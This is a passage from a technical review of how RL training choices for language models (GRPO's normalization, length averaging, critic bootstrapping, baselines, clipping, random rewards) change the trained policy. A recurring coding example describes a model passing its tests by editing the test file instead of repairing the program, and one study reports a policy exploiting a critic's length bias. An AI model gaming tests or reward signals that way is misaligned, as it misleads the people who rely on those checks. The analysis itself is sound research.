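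*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size that suits the local curvature of the objective on each prompt. It also tests a scheme that draws each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so training keeps the adaptive steps while the objective returns to the average success rate. If the paper is right about the step size, developers can get that benefit without changing the optimum.

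### GRPO's resting point under a KL penalty

Once there is a KL penalty, the division moves the optimum even on a single prompt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for GRPO's stationary policies, which are the ones that its update leaves unchanged. They find that

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-A(y)/\beta},$$

where A(y) is the average advantage GRPO gives to response y when the rest of the group also comes from π. The formula for π* has exp(r/β) in place of the factor 1/(1 − A/β). Since A depends on π, the equation defines the policy only implicitly, but for prompts with two possible outcomes Vojnovic and Yun solve it.

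The difference arises because GRPO divides the reward by σ, which varies by prompt and changes with the policy. Dividing by σ has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying β by σ, so each prompt has its own penalty weight. As the policy settles on one answer, σ shrinks, the penalty weakens, and the policy can settle on that answer more firmly.

The other feature is the form of the penalty, which GRPO adds as a separate term and estimates by averaging over responses that the policy wrote before the update. The estimate is correct at the start of each update, but the optimizer differentiates only the quantity inside the average and ignores how new weights would change the responses. The resulting gradient is that of the KL divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped, which mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference model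 would give.

The three-answer example from the previous section shows the size of each effect. The reference model is right 30% of the time, β is 0.5, and groups are very large. Vojnovic and Yun's equations give these shares of right answers at the point where training settles:

| | Advantage not divided by σ | Advantage divided by σ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with the true KL gradient | 0.76 | 1.00 |
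| GRPO's penalty | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The top left cell is π*, and the bottom right is standard GRPO. With groups of two, standard GRPO would settle at 0.71, so its optimum also depends on the group size, which is not in the formula for π*. The top right combination can also have more than one optimum. With β at 2, a policy that starts at 30% climbs to 54% and stops, while one that starts above about 99.2% climbs to 100%.

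With right-or-wrong rewards and the small β that developers typically use, the difference is negligible because both optima give correct answers almost 100% of the time. The gap becomes large when the rewards for a prompt differ only slightly. Suppose every response to a prompt is correct, but the scorer adds a bonus of 0.04 for a certain format, which the reference model uses 30% of the time. At β = 0.04, the default in a widely used training library, π* uses the format 54% of the time. GRPO with large groups would use it 99.9% of the time, because dividing by σ removes information about the bonus's size. If the group also contained wrong answers, they would account for most of σ and the bonus would matter much less.

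The division changes how strongly the policy prefers higher rewards, but it does not favour one of two equally rewarded responses over the other. B remains twice as likely as C in every cell of the table, and in the coding example, repairing the program would still be 200 times as common as editing the test file. The change matters for learned goals mainly where there are small, incidental rewards.

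Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping and assume the policy can take any form on each prompt, so whether a trained network reaches their resting points is an open question. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) provides some evidence on a related case, a reward with a bonus for varied answers. For groups of four, the calculated resting split between two answers is 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695.

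Vojnovic and Yun also identify the two changes that recover π*. The first drops the division by σ, and the second weights each penalty term by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one, which gives the penalty its correct gradient.

### Overconfident forecasts

Bereket and Leskovec measured a much larger effect when outcomes involve chance. They trained models to state the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The average reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one, so an algorithm that maximizes it should produce honest forecasts.

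Bereket and Leskovec's first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, it used a table of probabilities over 99 possible forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99. The second test used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and data from a laboratory screen in which biologists used CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes in human cells. Given a gene and a description of a pattern of cell activity, the model had to estimate the chance that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. They tested it on genes not in the training set.

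The table below gives the calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the answer was yes. For accuracy, a forecast counts as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%.

| Method | Trains a critic | Divides by σ | Calibration error, artificial | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | Yes | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
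| GRPO without the division | No | No | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | No | No | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | Yes | No | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On the artificial questions, GRPO forecast 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it. Accuracy didn't change, since it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls. GRPO was also worse than the other methods at ranking cases. The chance that it gave a higher probability to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case was 0.75 on the artificial data, against 0.82 for the other methods, and 0.69 on the CRISPR data, against 0.72.

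To explain this, Bereket and Leskovec compare the true advantage of a forecast with the one GRPO computes. If p is the true probability of "yes" and r(p̂, 1) and r(p̂, 0) are the rewards for forecast p̂ after a "yes" and a "no", the true advantage is

$$A(\hat p)=p\,\big[r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big]+(1-p)\,\big[r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big],$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the policy's average rewards after each outcome. GRPO's version is approximately

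$$A_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\hat p)\approx\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\,\big[r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big]+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\,\big[r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big].$$

All the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome, so GRPO divides by σ₁ when the answer was yes and by σ₀ when it was no. σ₁ and σ₀ can be very different.

If a group contains two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.8, and the true probability is 0.7, the higher forecast beats the group's average log score by 0.14 after a "yes" and falls short by 0.35 after a "no". The shortfall is larger because the logarithm gives confident mistakes a heavy penalty. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an expected advantage of −0.003, so the two forecasts are almost equally good, as they should be when the truth is halfway between them. GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which for two forecasts equals the size of the advantage, so 0.14 becomes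 +1 and −0.35 becomes −1. The higher forecast's expected advantage is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the update pushes towards it. The same happens with any pair of forecasts, however extreme, as long as "yes" is the likelier outcome. The division removes the size of the penalty for confident mistakes, which is what keeps forecasts honest.

In simulations with larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias is small while the forecasts are spread out and grows as they become more confident, so it reinforces itself. They found a similar bias with the Brier score, a reward based on squared error.

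This is the clearest evidence against premise 1, because the algorithms had the same reward, starting model and data but produced different behaviour on the task they trained on. RLOO and GRPO without the division also have no critic, and they were as well calibrated as PPO, so the missing critic did not cause the difference. A version of PPO that divided each prompt's advantages by that prompt's own σ should be overconfident in the same way. PPO trainers that normalize advantages usually do so across the whole batch, which scales all prompts and outcomes together.

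Clipping and length averaging don't explain the gap either. On the artificial data, clipping had almost no effect, even with a threshold so tight that it applied constantly, and PPO's calibration error never exceeded 0.008 in any setting. Bereket and Leskovec switched off length averaging for every method in the CRISPR experiment. GRPO's validation reward in that experiment started to fall early in training, but they evaluated it at the same late step as the other methods to see where it was heading. A developer who kept the best version of the model would probably have stopped sooner and got better forecasts, which would have narrowed the CRISPR gap.

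### Length averaging

GRPO also divides each response's loss by the number of tokens in the response. If a correct response has an advantage of +1, each of its tokens gets a weight of 0.005 when it is 200 tokens long and 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. The weights for an incorrect response with an advantage of −1 are the same but negative, so a longer one is penalised less per token. Training therefore favours short responses when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong.

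Liu and colleagues argue that this partly explains why reasoning models' responses become longer during reinforcement learning, which many researchers take as a sign that the model is learning to reflect on its answers. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and found that, under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Their fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the length and drops the division by σ. With it, responses stopped growing out of proportion and incorrect responses were much shorter, while accuracy held up.

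*RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently describes the same bias. In a supervised version of the experiment, without reinforcement learning, training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. This fits the view that incorrect responses cause much of the growth in length.

Length averaging, unlike the division by σ, can give different weights to two responses that earn the same reward. If a model can pass its tests either by editing the test file in 200 tokens or by repairing the program in 1,000, and both attempts get the same advantage, each token of the edit gets five times the weight of each token of the repair. This preference comes from neither the reward nor the reference model. None of these studies tested such a case, and the repair might be shorter in practice, but the example shows how a training detail could favour one goal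 over another that earns the same reward.

This too is a poor argument for critics. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found length averaging in all of them, although the PPO objective does not contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

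### Bias from the critic

PPO can miss the shared optimum for a different reason, which involves the critic. Bootstrapping at λ below 1 can reduce variance, but it biases the advantage estimate and makes it more sensitive to the critic's errors, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains.

Suppose a response can open with X, which leads to success 40% of the time, or Y, which leads to success 60% of the time, and the critic predicts 70% for X and 60% for Y. At λ = 0, the opening's credit comes entirely from the critic, so the update favours X, the worse opening. At λ = 1, it favours Y. At values in between, the result depends on how soon the critic's prediction for X drops to 40%. If it drops after n further tokens, the correction reaches the opening with weight λⁿ, and the update favours Y only if λⁿ exceeds one third. With λ = 0.95, the drop has to come within 21 tokens. If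 the prediction stays too high until the final token of a long answer, the update still favours X.

Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, derive the missing term exactly. A policy's expected reward equals the critic's prediction at the start plus the sum of the critic's residuals along the way, where a residual is the gap between a prediction and the reward plus the next prediction. The basic actor-critic update, which takes the critic's values at face value, leaves out one effect of changing the policy: the new policy visits different states, and so meets different residuals. The difference between the true gradient and the actor-critic update is

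$$\nabla_\theta J-\nabla_\theta^{\text{critic}}J=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\theta}\big[\delta(s,a)\big],$$

where d_θ describes how often the policy reaches each state and action, and the derivative treats the residuals δ as fixed. The term steers the policy towards places that the critic underrates and away from those it overrates. In the example, X has a residual of −0.3 and Y has none, so adding the term lowers the credit for X from 0.7 to 0.4, and Y comes out ahead.

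The fix is to train a second critic to predict the first one's accumulated residuals and to add its output to the update. Wen and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, where it beat the standard methods. The closest, an ordinary actor-critic, reached a similar final reward but needed over 150,000 more steps. In three simulated control tasks, a popular algorithm with this fix learned faster than the original, and in one it also reached a higher final reward. These problems are small and have little in common with language models, and in the grid world the bias seems to have slowed learning more than it reduced final performance.

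That pattern arises because the critic keeps learning from new outcomes, so an error like the one about X tends to disappear, and if the critic becomes exact, the gap closes. The optimum moves only if errors persist, for example because the critic network cannot represent the true values, lags behind a changing policy, or learns from its own predictions instead of observed rewards. Wei and colleagues avoid the last problem by training the critic only on observed rewards, even when the policy's advantages use bootstrapping. They also point out that larger batches average out noise but not bias, so with an imperfect critic the update's direction stays somewhat wrong however many responses a developer samples.

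In experiments with language models, a little bias can still help. *Le Critique* (2026) compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, which gives the observed outcome about 40% of the weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. The lower value gave significantly higher reward, averaged over two runs. But in *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), when a system crash or similar event cut an attempt short, assuming a future reward of zero led to faster learning and more success than using the critic's forecast. Zero is also a biased estimate, but a predictable one. Both studies measured reward or success, which does not show whether the policies were heading for different optima.

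Premise 1 therefore holds for fewer algorithms than its supporters assume. In theory, PPO at λ = 1, RLOO, and GRPO with its divisions removed and its penalty corrected share an optimum. Standard GRPO and heavily bootstrapped PPO do not share it, each for a different reason.

| Design choice | Does it move the optimum? | Direction | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from a critic (λ = 1) or from other responses | No | None | None needed |
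| Discarding unanimous groups | No | None | None needed |
| Dividing by σ, fixed rewards, no KL penalty | Only if prompts compete for the network's capacity | Towards prompts the model nearly always or never solves | Drop the division, or sample prompts in proportion to σ |
| Dividing by σ, with a KL penalty | Yes | Depends on group size; in large groups, towards higher reward, however small the difference | Drop the division |
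| Dividing by σ, outcomes that involve chance | Yes | Towards extreme forecasts | Drop the division |
| GRPO's separate KL term | Yes | Towards keeping responses the reference model would give | Weight the term by the ratio of new to old probability |
| Averaging the loss over response length | Yes, when some answers are wrong or several are right | Towards short correct and long incorrect responses | Divide by a constant |
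| Bootstrapping at λ below 1 | Only if the critic's errors persist | Towards whatever the critic overrates | Raise λ, train the critic on observed rewards, or add a second critic for the residuals |

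## One optimum, different routes to it

The second premise of the shared-optimum argument is that training reaches the optimum, or comes close enough that the difference does not matter. Comparing PPO at λ = 1 with RLOO is a fair test of this premise because both follow the gradient of the same objective on average. But a training run is a single sequence of sampled responses, and each update changes which responses the policy samples next. Two methods with the same average gradient can therefore produce different policies.

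### Two baselines with the same average and the same noise

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.7. The policy keeps a score for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The scores start equal, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. At each step the policy samples one answer, and the update adds (r − b)/π to that answer's score, where r is the reward, b is the baseline and π is the answer's current probability. This is a natural-gradient step, which corrects the ordinary gradient for how strongly each change in the weights affects the policy's behaviour. For a table of scores, the correction amounts to dividing by π.

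The policy's preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a baseline of 0.55, sampling the better answer raises its score by 0.45/0.5, so the gap widens by 0.9. Sampling the worse answer raises its score by 0.15/0.5, so the gap shrinks by 0.3. The table compares this baseline with two others.

| Baseline | Change in the gap if the better answer is drawn | Change if the worse answer is drawn | Mean | Variance |
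|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.85 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.15 | −0.3 | +0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

The first and last baselines are equally good by the usual measures, since their updates have the same average and the same noise. But the low baseline raises the probability of whichever answer the policy sampled, and the high one lowers it.

With the low baseline, drawing the worse answer first raises its probability from 50% to 57%. A second such draw in a row raises it to 64%, and a third to 69%. If the streak continues, each draw adds about 0.15 to the worse answer's score, and the better answer's probability shrinks exponentially. The policy has about a 1.6% chance of drawing only the worse answer forever, and streaks that start later add to the risk of lock-in.

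With the high baseline, every draw of the worse answer lowers that answer's score by at least 0.45, so the policy cannot get stuck there. But drawing the better answer lowers its score too, so the policy explores more and never quite settles. It drifts away from the better answer until it samples the worse one again, then jumps back.

### Runs that settle on the wrong answer

Chung, Thomas and colleagues call these two patterns committal and non-committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020). They studied both in bandits, which are one-step choices among fixed options. Their main example has three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chooses the best option less than 1% of the time, the second-best 12% of the time and the worst 88% of the time.

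At each step they calculated the baseline that minimizes variance. They ran natural-gradient training 15 times with that baseline, 15 times with one 0.5 lower and 15 times with one 0.5 higher. The lower and higher baselines give equal variance. Some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline ended on the 0.7 option, while all the runs with the higher baseline reached the best option.

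They also proved that, in a bandit of this kind, the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of ending on a suboptimal option, while a noisier baseline reaches the best option with certainty. Any baseline between the top two rewards has this guarantee, because drawing the best option raises its score and drawing any other option lowers that option's score, so every update favors the best option. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, the second-best reward, and from then on each draw of the second-best option raises that option's score.

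Larger steps make lock-in more common. In a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the share of 100 runs that ended on the wrong option rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased.

The problem arises because the policy produces its own training data. Chung and colleagues showed that training reaches the best option with any bounded baseline if a separate sampler keeps trying every option often enough and the update corrects for the difference between the sampler's probabilities and the policy's.

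### What an accurate critic does for exploration

An exact critic would predict the policy's average reward, which in the two-answer example is 0.7 + 0.3p, where p is the probability of the better answer. This average always lies between the two rewards, so every update widens the gap between the two answers' scores. With three answers worth 1, 0.7 and 0, the second-best answer can still have a positive advantage. Its advantage is 0.7 times the probability of the worst answer minus 0.3 times the probability of the best. Drawing it raises its score only while the worst answer is at least 0.43 times as likely as the best, and lowers its score after that.

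Mei and colleagues proved a general version in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023). With positive rewards and no baseline, each draw of an option adds a fixed amount to its score. During a long streak of one option, the probability of all the others shrinks exponentially, and the policy may never try them again. With the average reward as the baseline, the amount added shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, because the average gets closer to the favoured option's reward. The other options' probability then shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy is certain to try the other options eventually.

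The baseline has this effect because it makes natural-gradient updates less aggressive. The usual explanation for baselines, that they reduce variance, does not apply here, since Mei and colleagues show that the variance of these updates has no upper bound with or without the baseline.

A policy can take a long time to reach the optimum. In one simulation with 20 options, the best was worth 0.97 and the second-best 0.95. The policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best, and the rewards were very noisy. The average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million steps, so training would have appeared finished long before the policy moved to the best option.

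These results use the true average reward, which a real critic has to learn. A critic that lags behind an improving policy acts as a low baseline, like the one in the first section that pushed up all four correct answers. A critic that overestimates the policy's reward acts as a high baseline. Group baselines avoid both errors in the two-answer example, because the update favours the better answer if a group contains both and changes nothing if it contains only one. The bandit results therefore show that an inaccurate baseline can make a policy commit too early, even though it leaves the average update unchanged. They don't show that using a critic, or not using one, has this effect.

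### How much of this applies to language models

Chung and colleagues say that their theory does not easily extend to problems with several steps, so they ran an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The most valuable goal was in the farthest room, so the agent had to pass up the nearer ones to reach it. Policies trained with lower baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up unable to reach any goal in the time allowed. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more but did not fully converge either.

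Mei and colleagues extend their theorem to multi-step problems, but they assume that training can start from every state. Language models always start from a prompt, so if the policy never writes a particular sentence, training never visits that state.

The choice of optimizer further limits the comparison, because both sets of theorems concern the natural gradient. Chung and colleagues proved that in the two-option bandit, the policy does converge to the best option under the ordinary gradient, although in experiments it could still stay near the wrong one for a long time. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and neither set of theorems covers it. A language model also uses one set of weights for every prompt, and each update may combine thousands of responses, so a single unlucky draw has much less effect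 than in a bandit.

The feedback between sampling and updating carries over from bandits to language models. A policy that stops producing some kind of response gets no further evidence about it. Published experiments often run for only a few hundred steps, so a guarantee that training will find the best response after millions of steps is of little use to them. The bandit results are good evidence that the same average update can lead to different endpoints, but they can't show how often this happens in language models.

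### Ties

The routes discussed so far differ in whether they reach the optimum. When several policies are tied for best, knowing that a run reached an optimum doesn't tell us which one it reached.

The example from "The optimum that the KL penalty defines" has a wrong answer, A, and two right answers, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With a KL penalty, B is twice as likely as C at the optimum. Without the penalty, every policy that never answers A earns the full reward, whether it always answers B, always answers C or mixes them.

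The natural gradient and the ordinary gradient then give different results, even when both are computed exactly. The natural gradient raises the scores of B and C at the same rate, because they earn the same reward, so B stays twice as likely as C. The ordinary gradient multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability, so B's score rises twice as fast as C's at first, and the ratio grows as B's lead grows. For a table of scores, the odds of B against C are as follows.

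| Probability of a right answer | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 |
| 76% | 2 : 1 | 3.5 : 1 |
| 90% | 2 : 1 | 5 : 1 |
| 99% | 2 : 1 | 14 : 1 |

This is an implicit bias, a preference that comes from the training procedure and not from the objective. In the coding example, program repairs start out 200 times as common as edits to the test file, and the natural gradient keeps that ratio. Under the ordinary gradient, repairs are about 4,000 times as common by the time the model passes 99% of its tests. If the reference model produced edits more often than repairs, the ordinary gradient would increase that gap in the same way. The example uses a table of scores instead of a real network, so its numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

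Ties matter in practice because some recent recipes have no KL penalty. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) define the goal of training on automatically checked answers as expected reward alone, and they set the KL coefficient to zero in their GRPO experiments. Kang and colleagues (2026) also used no KL penalty in the GRPO runs they compared with VIMPO.

A very small penalty makes the optimum unique again, but does little to move a policy towards it. At β = 0.0005, the value VIMPO used, a policy that always answers correctly loses only about 0.0001 of the reward for one correct answer if it favours B by 14 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. In a run of ordinary length, noise in the rewards would hide a difference this small.

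### Stopping early

Developers stop training when the compute budget runs out or the test score levels off, rather than at an optimum, so the stopping point is part of the method.

With the exact natural gradient and no penalty, the effect of stopping has a simple formula. Each answer's score rises at a rate equal to its reward, apart from a shift shared by all the answers, which does not affect probabilities. After a total step size of t, the policy is

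$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(t\,r(x,y)\big).$$

Training without the KL penalty until time t gives the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/t. Stopping at t = 2, for example, gives the same policy as β = 0.5, with probabilities of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25 for A, B and C. Stopping early therefore acts as a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The ordinary gradient follows a different path. By the time A has fallen to 0.24, B is at 0.59 and C at 0.17. This is not the KL optimum for any β, because B and C are no longer in a 2 to 1 ratio. Two developers who use different optimizers can therefore end up with policies that succeed in different ways, even with the same rewards, starting model and success rate.

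### Random rewards

In the extreme case, all policies tie because the reward doesn't depend on the response. If a coin toss decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, every policy earns 0.5 on average and the true gradient is zero everywhere. Any consistent change in the policy must come from the algorithm, the starting model or chance.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this experiment with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained on mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, started at 49.4% and rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

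They traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before reinforcement learning, it did this 65% of the time, although it had no way to run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28%. With random rewards, the share that contained code rose to about 95%. With correct rewards it also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. Random rewards therefore strengthened a habit that happened to be useful. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked that habit or used it badly, mostly gained little or got worse.

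Shao and colleagues propose GRPO's clipping as the explanation. Clipping often limits the change in a token's probability to about 20% of its starting value, so a token at 50% can gain about 10 percentage points from one batch, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. The limit on decreases is also proportional. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* examines the two limits separately. The limit on increases makes the policy less random, and at standard settings this outweighs the opposite effect of the limit on decreases, even with random rewards.

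As a rough calculation, suppose a random reward moves a rare token's score up or down by 0.3. Its probability then grows by 35% or shrinks by 26%. The increase exceeds the 20% limit by more than the decrease does, so clipping removes more from the increases. Over many batches, rare tokens lose probability to common ones.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 steps, but the runs were erratic and some improved a lot by chance. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping and wrote that these gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

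Later studies disagree about nearly every part of this account.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) reproduced the gain on MATH-500 but attributed it to memorization. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none from a benchmark published after its release. On new arithmetic problems generated by a program, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

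Memorization and clipping are compatible explanations, since clipping could make a memorized solution more likely. The benchmark results weaken any claim that models learn mathematics from random rewards.

Chen and colleagues dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and turning it off often improved accuracy. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, but this doesn't rule out a large effect from clipping over many responses. With random rewards, the unclipped part pushes in a random direction for each response and mostly cancels, so its total after 300 responses is only about 17 times its size for one. If the clipping correction always pushed the same way, its total would be 300 times its size for one, and at a ratio of 17 the two totals would be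 about equal. The runs without clipping are better evidence, but they conflict with those of Shao and colleagues. Both groups saw large differences between runs, so neither result can settle the question.

The two groups agree more on how clipping affects randomness. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the policy became steadily more predictable with clipping and less predictable without it. They also found gains from random rewards in stronger models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, including a version of Llama trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may also have memorized the benchmark, did not show the same gains.

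To explain why stronger models do better, Chen and colleagues calculate how much credit correct responses lose under random rewards. The loss is n(G − n)/G for a group of G responses of which n are correct, so it is 4 when 8 of 16 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve, because the expected credit for the correct responses is zero in both cases.

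Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, which fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, and the direction could depend on the random seed. In a bandit with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the option that was likelier at the start, while REINFORCE had no such tendency. PPO has a critic, but GRPO and RLOO do not, so the critic does not explain which algorithms changed accuracy. The shortcuts that PPO and GRPO share, such as clipping, are a likelier cause. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but this cannot by itself push the model in a particular direction when the rewards are independent of the responses.

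The drift is compatible with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping hardly affects learning when rewards are informative, because a small bias matters most when they are not.

*Checking the Checkers (2026)*, a review of research on errors in automatic scoring, lists clipping, memorized benchmarks and model strength as competing explanations and treats the question as open. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including runs with uninformative rewards as a control. The finding relevant to the second premise is that algorithms with the same expected gradient for a reward can behave differently when that gradient is zero. None of these studies tested what the models would pursue in a new situation, so they provide evidence about the models' habits but not their goals.

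### Credit for a response and credit for a token

At λ = 1, the whole-response credit of RLOO and the token-level credit of PPO's critic are the same on average. For a given token, RLOO subtracts a baseline for the whole prompt, while PPO subtracts the critic's prediction for the response so far. Neither baseline depends on the token the policy is about to choose, so the identity from the first section applies to both.

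The algorithms' updates differ in any finite batch. Suppose a model is equally likely to try a good method, which solves a problem 90% of the time, or a poor one, which solves it 10% of the time. It may also add a closing remark that doesn't affect correctness. In one batch of four, the two responses that use the good method are correct and happen to include the remark, while the two that use the poor method are wrong and happen to omit it.

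With whole-response credit and a baseline of 0.5, the choice to add the remark gets +0.5 in both correct responses, and the choice to omit it gets −0.5 in both wrong ones, so all four updates make the remark more likely. An exact critic would predict 0.9 after the good method and 0.1 after the poor one. The credits for adding and omitting the remark would then be only +0.1 and −0.1, one fifth as large, and most of the credit would go to the choice of method.

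Over many batches, the pushes for and against the remark cancel under both approaches. But the credit on that choice has a variance of 0.25 with whole-response credit and 0.09 with the exact critic, so whole-response credit needs about 2.8 times as many responses to average out equally well. A learned critic would reduce the variance less, and a bad one could add noise. Whether the reduction justifies training a critic depends on the batch size, which "Why laboratories dropped the critic and why some are bringing it back" discusses.

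A critic could plausibly change what a model learns without changing the optimum, because habits that happen to accompany success get less reinforcement if the critic already predicts that success is likely. A critic cannot help with random rewards, though. Even an exact critic would predict 0.5 at every token, which makes its credit identical to whole-response credit, so the drift of PPO in Oertell and colleagues' experiments is not surprising.

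Responses with and without the remark also earn the same reward, so if the remark becomes common by chance, the reward will not make it rare again. A KL penalty would pull its probability back towards the reference model's, but without that penalty, nothing in the objective would do so.

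## What a critic can leave behind in the trained model

*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy after training a language model with a critic, and that trainers either do not save the critic's weights or do not release them. A discarded critic can affect the deployed model only through the changes it made to the policy during training. Its predictions set the size and sign of the policy's updates, and if the two networks share weights, the critic's own training changes the policy as well. A critic can also affect the model's output directly if the developer keeps it and uses it while the model generates text.

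### A separate critic, discarded after training

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a common setup for language models, in which the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and the critic as a copy of the reward model. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a separate critic with the same architecture as the policy.

A critic of this kind gives the policy only one number per token, the advantage. The critic may rate a step highly because the algebra is right, or because steps written in a confident tone tended to precede high rewards. The policy gets the same advantage, say +0.2, either way, and the policy's own features determine how the update carries over to other prompts.

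The critic's features therefore don't transfer to the policy, but its scores can still shape what the policy learns. With λ well below 1 and enough samples, the policy learns which continuations the critic scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The critic's scores for text that the policy never writes have no effect. In the T1 runs λ is 1, so by the baseline identity the critic does not change the expected update, apart from the effects of clipping.

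Even a constant error in the critic can teach the model to write longer responses. Suppose the critic overrates every unfinished response by 0.1. At λ = 0, the error cancels from one token to the next, so tokens that continue the response get no penalty. The token that ends the response gets the whole −0.1, because there the observed reward replaces the prediction, so the update discourages stopping. At λ = 1, every token gets the same −0.1, and the effect averages out over many samples. At λ = 0.95, the last token gets −0.1, a token 20 places earlier gets −0.036, and one 100 places earlier gets −0.0006, so the update still slightly favors early choices that lead to longer responses. The habit grows only while the critic stays too optimistic.

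A policy can pick up a critic's quirks from its scores alone. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), researchers froze a trained critic and used its scores as both the reward and the baseline, so that training needed no labels. The critic's scores were biased by response length, and the policy exploited this bias until the researchers reduced each corrected score to a pass or a fail. With that change, the method matched PPO trained on real labels. Ordinary PPO has some protection against this problem because new outcomes keep correcting the critic and observed rewards still enter the advantages.

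The best test of what else might pass from critic to actor used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on these games with PPO. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's features held 37% more information about future reward than the features of a shared network. This is surprising because the critic's training no longer updated the actor's weights.

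They considered two explanations. Training on the advantages might lead the actor to extract the same information as the critic. Or the critic might steer the agent into situations where the screen reveals more about future reward, so that the actor's features hold more of this information even though the actor is no better at extracting it. To separate the two, they measured what fraction of the information on the screen the actor's features captured. It did not change significantly, which favours the second explanation. When they gave the critic alone an extra training objective, the agent usually went on to collect data richer in the kind of information that the objective emphasized. This steering generally lowered the agents' scores.

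The networks were small and learned from images, and the measurements of information are estimates. If the result carries over to language models, a separate critic changes which responses the model writes and therefore trains on, but does not give the model the critic's way of representing a problem.

### Shared weights

In a shared design, one network processes the input and two small output layers, called heads, produce the action probabilities and the value prediction. The optimizer then minimizes a combined loss,

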